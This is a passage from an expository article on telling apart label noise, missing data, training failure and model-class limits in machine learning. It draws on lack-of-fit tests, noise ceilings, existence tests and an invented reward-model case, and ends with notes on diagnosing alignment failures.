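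With few labels per item, the estimated ceiling on accuracy is too high. If 70 per cent of judges prefer one answer, the ceiling is 70 per cent. But three randomly chosen judges all agree 37 per cent of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the average majority among three is 79 per cent. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias shrinks quickly as labels are added when most items are clear-cut. One of its examples is CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the ten classes merged into two. With about 50 labels per photograph, the estimated lowest error is too low by at most 0.3 percentage points.

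The repeated labels must also be collected under the same conditions as the test labels. The people who relabelled CIFAR-10 saw shrunken photographs, whereas the original labels in effect described the full-sized ones. The estimated minimum error was therefore higher than the error of an existing network, which is impossible for a true minimum. Clearer instructions can also raise the ceiling. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), they increased unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct from 61 to 75 per cent.

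The same agreement rate can imply different ceilings on a model's accuracy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the two judgements independent, then $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.68$, which gives $p=0.8$ and a ceiling of 80 per cent. If some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be 68 per cent. Telling these cases apart takes many judgements of each pair.

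### The lack-of-fit test

Statisticians have long used repeated measurements to check whether a formula has the wrong form. Suppose we have $n$ measurements at $c$ distinct inputs. Input $i$ has $n_i$ measurements $y_{ij}$, which average $\bar y_i$, and a fitted formula with $p$ weights predicts $\hat y_i$. The lack-of-fit F-test calculates

$$F=\frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar y_i-\hat y_i)^2\,/\,(c-p)}{\sum_i\sum_j (y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2\,/\,(n-c)}$$

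The denominator of $F$ estimates the noise from the differences between repeated measurements, so it doesn't depend on the formula. The numerator measures how far the averages of those measurements lie from the formula's predictions. If the formula has the right form, both estimate the same noise and $F$ is usually close to 1. If the form is wrong, the numerator also includes the misfit.

Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* fits a straight line to 11 records of new bank accounts at six different minimum deposits. The squared misfits add up to 13,594, and dividing by $6-2=4$ gives 3,398. The squared differences between repeats add up to 1,148, and dividing by $11-6=5$ gives 230. Dividing 3,398 by 230 gives an $F$ of 14.8. If a straight line were right, an $F$ at least this large would occur only 0.6 per cent of the time. More records at the same six deposits would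 not make a straight line fit. A low $F$ would not have proved the line right, because the test checks only those deposits and can miss a small misfit. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* advises plotting the misfits as well, since no single test is as informative as a plot.

The test doesn't carry over directly to large networks, for several reasons:

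- Photographs and prompts rarely occur twice, and without repeats there is no separate estimate of the noise.
- A large network often has more weights than there are distinct inputs, which makes $c-p$ negative. Replacing $p$ with a measure of the network's flexibility doesn't solve this. By the classical measure, any model that fits its training data exactly has a flexibility of $n$, as *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) points out, so very different networks get the same count.
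- The test assumes that fitting found the best weights. With a network, a high $F$ could come from optimisation error.

*Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) measures flexibility by how much a network's fitted values change when the training labels change. This count is more useful, but it doesn't show whether training found the best fit.

A researcher can estimate a network's error above the noise without counting its weights by measuring each held-out input several times. Suppose each input has five measurements with a noise variance of 1, and the mean squared gap between their averages and the network's predictions is 0.7. Noise in the averages contributes $1/5=0.2$, so the network's error above the noise is about 0.5. This figure still combines approximation, estimation and optimisation error, along with the effect of any missing input that stays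 the same across the repeats.

### Comparing training and held-out error

A large gap between training and held-out error suggests overfitting, but it doesn't show that the model class contains the right rule, because a lookup table also fits its training data perfectly.

When training error and held-out error are equally high, the usual causes are noise, missing inputs, a model class that cannot represent the constraint, or training that did not find a good fit. But developers often train large models on each example only once. If they record the error on each batch before the model learns from it, the training error is also a held-out error, so the two match even if more examples would help. To make the comparison meaningful, developers can measure the error again on examples the model has already trained on, or check whether the model can fit a few hundred examples after many passes.

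*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh examples at every step. In realistic settings the test errors were close, so a model's error may depend more on how quickly it learns than on how many different examples it has. If so, a researcher who stops training too early can mistake the remaining error for a limit of the model class.

### Looking for a solution directly

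An existence test looks for weights that solve the task. Finding them, as with the network written for the Luhn checksum, shows that the model class can represent the constraint, but a failed attempt proves little. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, asked a language model to read small tables of data and write every weight of a network without running any code. On three synthetic problems with nonlinear patterns, the written network reached the irreducible error. The language model failed on two other problems, but a different one then solved one of them.

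The other approach is to drop the network and choose its outputs directly, as with the free embeddings for search. If even the best possible outputs fail, then every network that produces outputs of that form must fail. A researcher must be certain that those outputs are the best possible to draw this conclusion, and the free-embedding test could not establish that. If free outputs succeed, their form isn't the obstacle, but the network may still be unable to compute them from its inputs.

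Training may also miss a solution that exists. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows how a standard transformer block can compute any true-or-false rule that depends on a cell and its two neighbours. But only some random starts led to the intended rule, and training sometimes found a different rule that also fitted the examples. Reading the right answer from a network's internal numbers is even weaker evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that even suitable random networks contain readable answers to simple logical questions, so a network may not use a readable answer in what it does next.

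*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an existence test to robot planners that predict the outcomes of many action sequences and choose the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. Whenever a planner failed, the researchers used the same measure to score a sequence they knew would work. If it scored better than every sequence the planner had tried, the planner would have chosen it if it had found it, so they call this a search failure. Otherwise it was a scoring failure, because the planner rated a bad sequence at least as highly as a good one.

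Search failures accounted for 52 of 62 failures on unseen Push-T tasks but none on Meta-World. To find out why the scoring failed on Meta-World, Jia and colleagues replaced the predicted outcomes with real ones. The cost formula then separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for predicted outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The problem was therefore in the predictions, not the cost formula. The labels have limits, because a larger search may still miss the solution after a search failure, and a planner with a scoring failure may also have missed good sequences.

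### Known rules and single changes

A researcher can also generate data from a known rule that resembles the real task. This data has no label noise or missing inputs, and the supply is unlimited. If the model learns the rule, the problem is probably in the real data, although the artificial task may be easier. If the model doesn't learn it, the problem is in either the model class or the training. Because the rule is known, the researcher can then try to write weights that implement it.

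Training a different class of model on data from the same source can show whether the data contain the pattern. In *Stochastic Summaries* (2026), short programs built from tens to hundreds of examples captured many patterns but failed on rules that require parts of an example to agree. The paper uses a transformer trained on the full pool of data as a control and concludes that the class of programs caused the failure. But the control can only show that the data contain the patterns the programs missed. Proving that no program in the class could express them requires an argument from the definition of the class.

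An experiment that changes one part of a model while keeping the data fixed also needs a control, because the new model may do better only because it is easier to train, as with the two-step robot policies. A good control adds the same number of weights without the ability in question. For a suspected jump, researchers could compare a network that has a selector with a continuous network of the same size.

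### Where the errors lie

A theory about a barrier usually predicts where errors will occur. A continuous network should fail near a jump, and a transformer that lacks depth should fail on longer inputs. It helps to write the prediction down before looking at the errors, because a researcher can find some pattern in almost any set of them.

Errors near a boundary can also come from noisy labels or too few training examples there. Judges disagree most about borderline cases, so labeling those cases several times can show whether noise is responsible. If a few hundred new examples from that region remove the errors, the model class was not the problem. When the target function has a jump, the clearest sign that the class cannot represent it is that the region of large errors keeps shrinking as training continues, while the worst error stays the same.

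### A reward model that stalls

The numbers in this example are invented. After several passes through the data, a reward model that gives each answer a single score predicts the judges' choice 68 per cent of the time on both training and held-out comparisons.

To find out why, the developers take 50 new prompts with six answers each. For each prompt, judges compare each of the 15 pairs of answers 40 times.

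| Predictor | Accuracy on the new prompts |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 68% |
| Best freely chosen scores, one per answer | 69% |
| Model that reads both answers together | 77% |
| Majority choice for each pair (the ceiling) | 78% |

Comparing every pair matters because separate pairs cannot reveal a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents tests for whether one score per item is enough. It proves that the tests have no power unless the comparisons include closed triangles, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. In each of nine professional basketball seasons, one of the tests rejected the assumption that each team has a single strength, though injuries and changes of form may be part of the reason.

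The way developers collect comparisons can also hide a cycle in people's preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that one score per answer can always fit the data if the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. So if a dataset pairs answers from a good chatbot with answers from a bad one and labels the good chatbot's answers as winners, single scores would fit it whatever people prefer.

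The developers estimate the ceiling by finding each pair's majority choice in half of the judgements and testing it on the other half. On average this slightly understates the ceiling, because the majority choice in the first half is sometimes wrong. For the free scores, only the order of the six answers affects accuracy, so they try all 720 orders for each prompt and keep the best. They choose and test the order on the same judgements, which slightly overstates its accuracy. Both errors narrow the measured gap between 69 and 78 per cent, so the true gap is probably a little larger than 9 points.

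A researcher could instead test the Bradley-Terry percentages, but those can be wrong even when a single order fits. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 per cent of the time, the order A-B-C correctly predicts the more frequent winner of each pair. Yet Bradley-Terry scores that match the first two results would give A a 69 per cent chance of beating C.

The reward model fails because it gives each answer a single score. No network with that restriction could do much better than 69 per cent on these pairs, so more data would improve the reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The model that reads both answers reaches 77 per cent with the same training data, so the data and the text of the answers contain nearly all the information needed. That model had to be tested on new prompts because it has more freedom to fit noise. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry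 Model* (2026) explains that scores for $n$ items have $n-1$ free values, while separate probabilities for every pair have $n(n-1)/2$, so six answers give 5 free values in the first case and 15 in the second.

The cycles may still come from a missing input. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* attributes language models' cycles to a mixture of orderings. It found that random noise around a single ordering could almost never explain the choices of seven models, even when the prompt's wording and the order of the options were fixed. If the judges in the invented case also follow different orderings, recording who made each choice could let ordinary scores work and raise the ceiling above 78 per cent. The developers can't rely on working out the types of judge afterwards, because *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that this is impossible from pairwise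 choices alone and requires rankings of three or more responses.

Now suppose that the best free scores had reached 77 per cent, with everything else unchanged. A single set of scores could then fit the judgements almost as well as possible, but the network's scores would fall 9 points short. Estimation error would be an unlikely cause, because the reward model does equally badly on its training data. The text would not be the cause either, since the model that reads both answers does well. The remaining possibilities would be a problem with training or a network that can't compute the right score from one answer at a time.

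The developers could train the same network for longer, restart training from different initial weights, or train the network to predict the free scores directly. If any of these brought it to 76 per cent on new prompts, the cause would have been optimisation error. If they all failed, the cause would still be unknown, and it would be sensible to try a larger network next.

### Why alignment failures are harder to diagnose

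Several of these tests require correct answers, but no written rule supplies them for harmless or honest behaviour, and repeated judgements are only a partial substitute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. It also reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that inconsistent judgements don't simply cancel out, though it doesn't show which verdicts were right. The choice of annotators can therefore change both the noise estimate and the target.

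Asking an AI system the same question repeatedly can show whether its mistakes are consistent or erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls consistent mistakes bias and erratic ones variance, and associates bias with pursuing the wrong objective. But consistent mistakes could also come from systematic labelling errors, a gap in the training data or a model class that cannot represent the constraint, so the other tests are still needed.

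When failures are rare, researchers need many outputs to compare designs. Suppose a chatbot produces something dangerous once in 100,000 outputs, and a new design halves that rate. Detecting the difference reliably would take about five million outputs from each version. Researchers can find failures faster by searching for prompts that cause them, but this search doesn't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

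A failure may also come from a part of the system outside the model. A search tool may return the wrong document and cause a wrong answer, or a filter may block a harmless request. To find the faulty component, researchers can replace the output of one component at a time with correct results, much as Jia and colleagues replaced predicted outcomes with real ones. If a chatbot answers correctly once it has the right document, the search tool was at fault. A barrier in the model may also do no harm if another component makes up for it, such as a calculator that does the arithmetic the model cannot.

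### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If developers mistake a barrier for a shortage of data, they pay for examples that can't solve the problem, as they would in the first version of the reward-model case. Extra data can also give false reassurance if it lowers only the average error. For a system that must never exceed a safety limit, that false reassurance could be worse than the wasted money.

Researchers who mistake a data or training problem for a limit of the model class may abandon a design that would have worked, as many did after the exclusive-or result. They may also switch to a richer class that needs more data, or add a constraint that turns out to be wrong and causes errors that more data cannot remove. In the second version of the case, switching to a model that compares pairs would raise accuracy, but the developers would needlessly give up the convenience of single scores.

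The robot planners are an example of choosing the wrong remedy. Where failures came from scoring, having the planner's model choose among recorded demonstrations solved at most 87 of 168 new Meta-World tasks, while averaging the demonstrations without the model solved 127. A search four times as large improved real outcomes only where failures came from search.

However, Jia and colleagues report that trying both of their main ways of using demonstrations would have revealed the better one in every setting. Trial and error may be enough when remedies are quick to try and failures do little harm. Diagnosis is more valuable when each attempt requires a long training run or a failed attempt could hurt someone.
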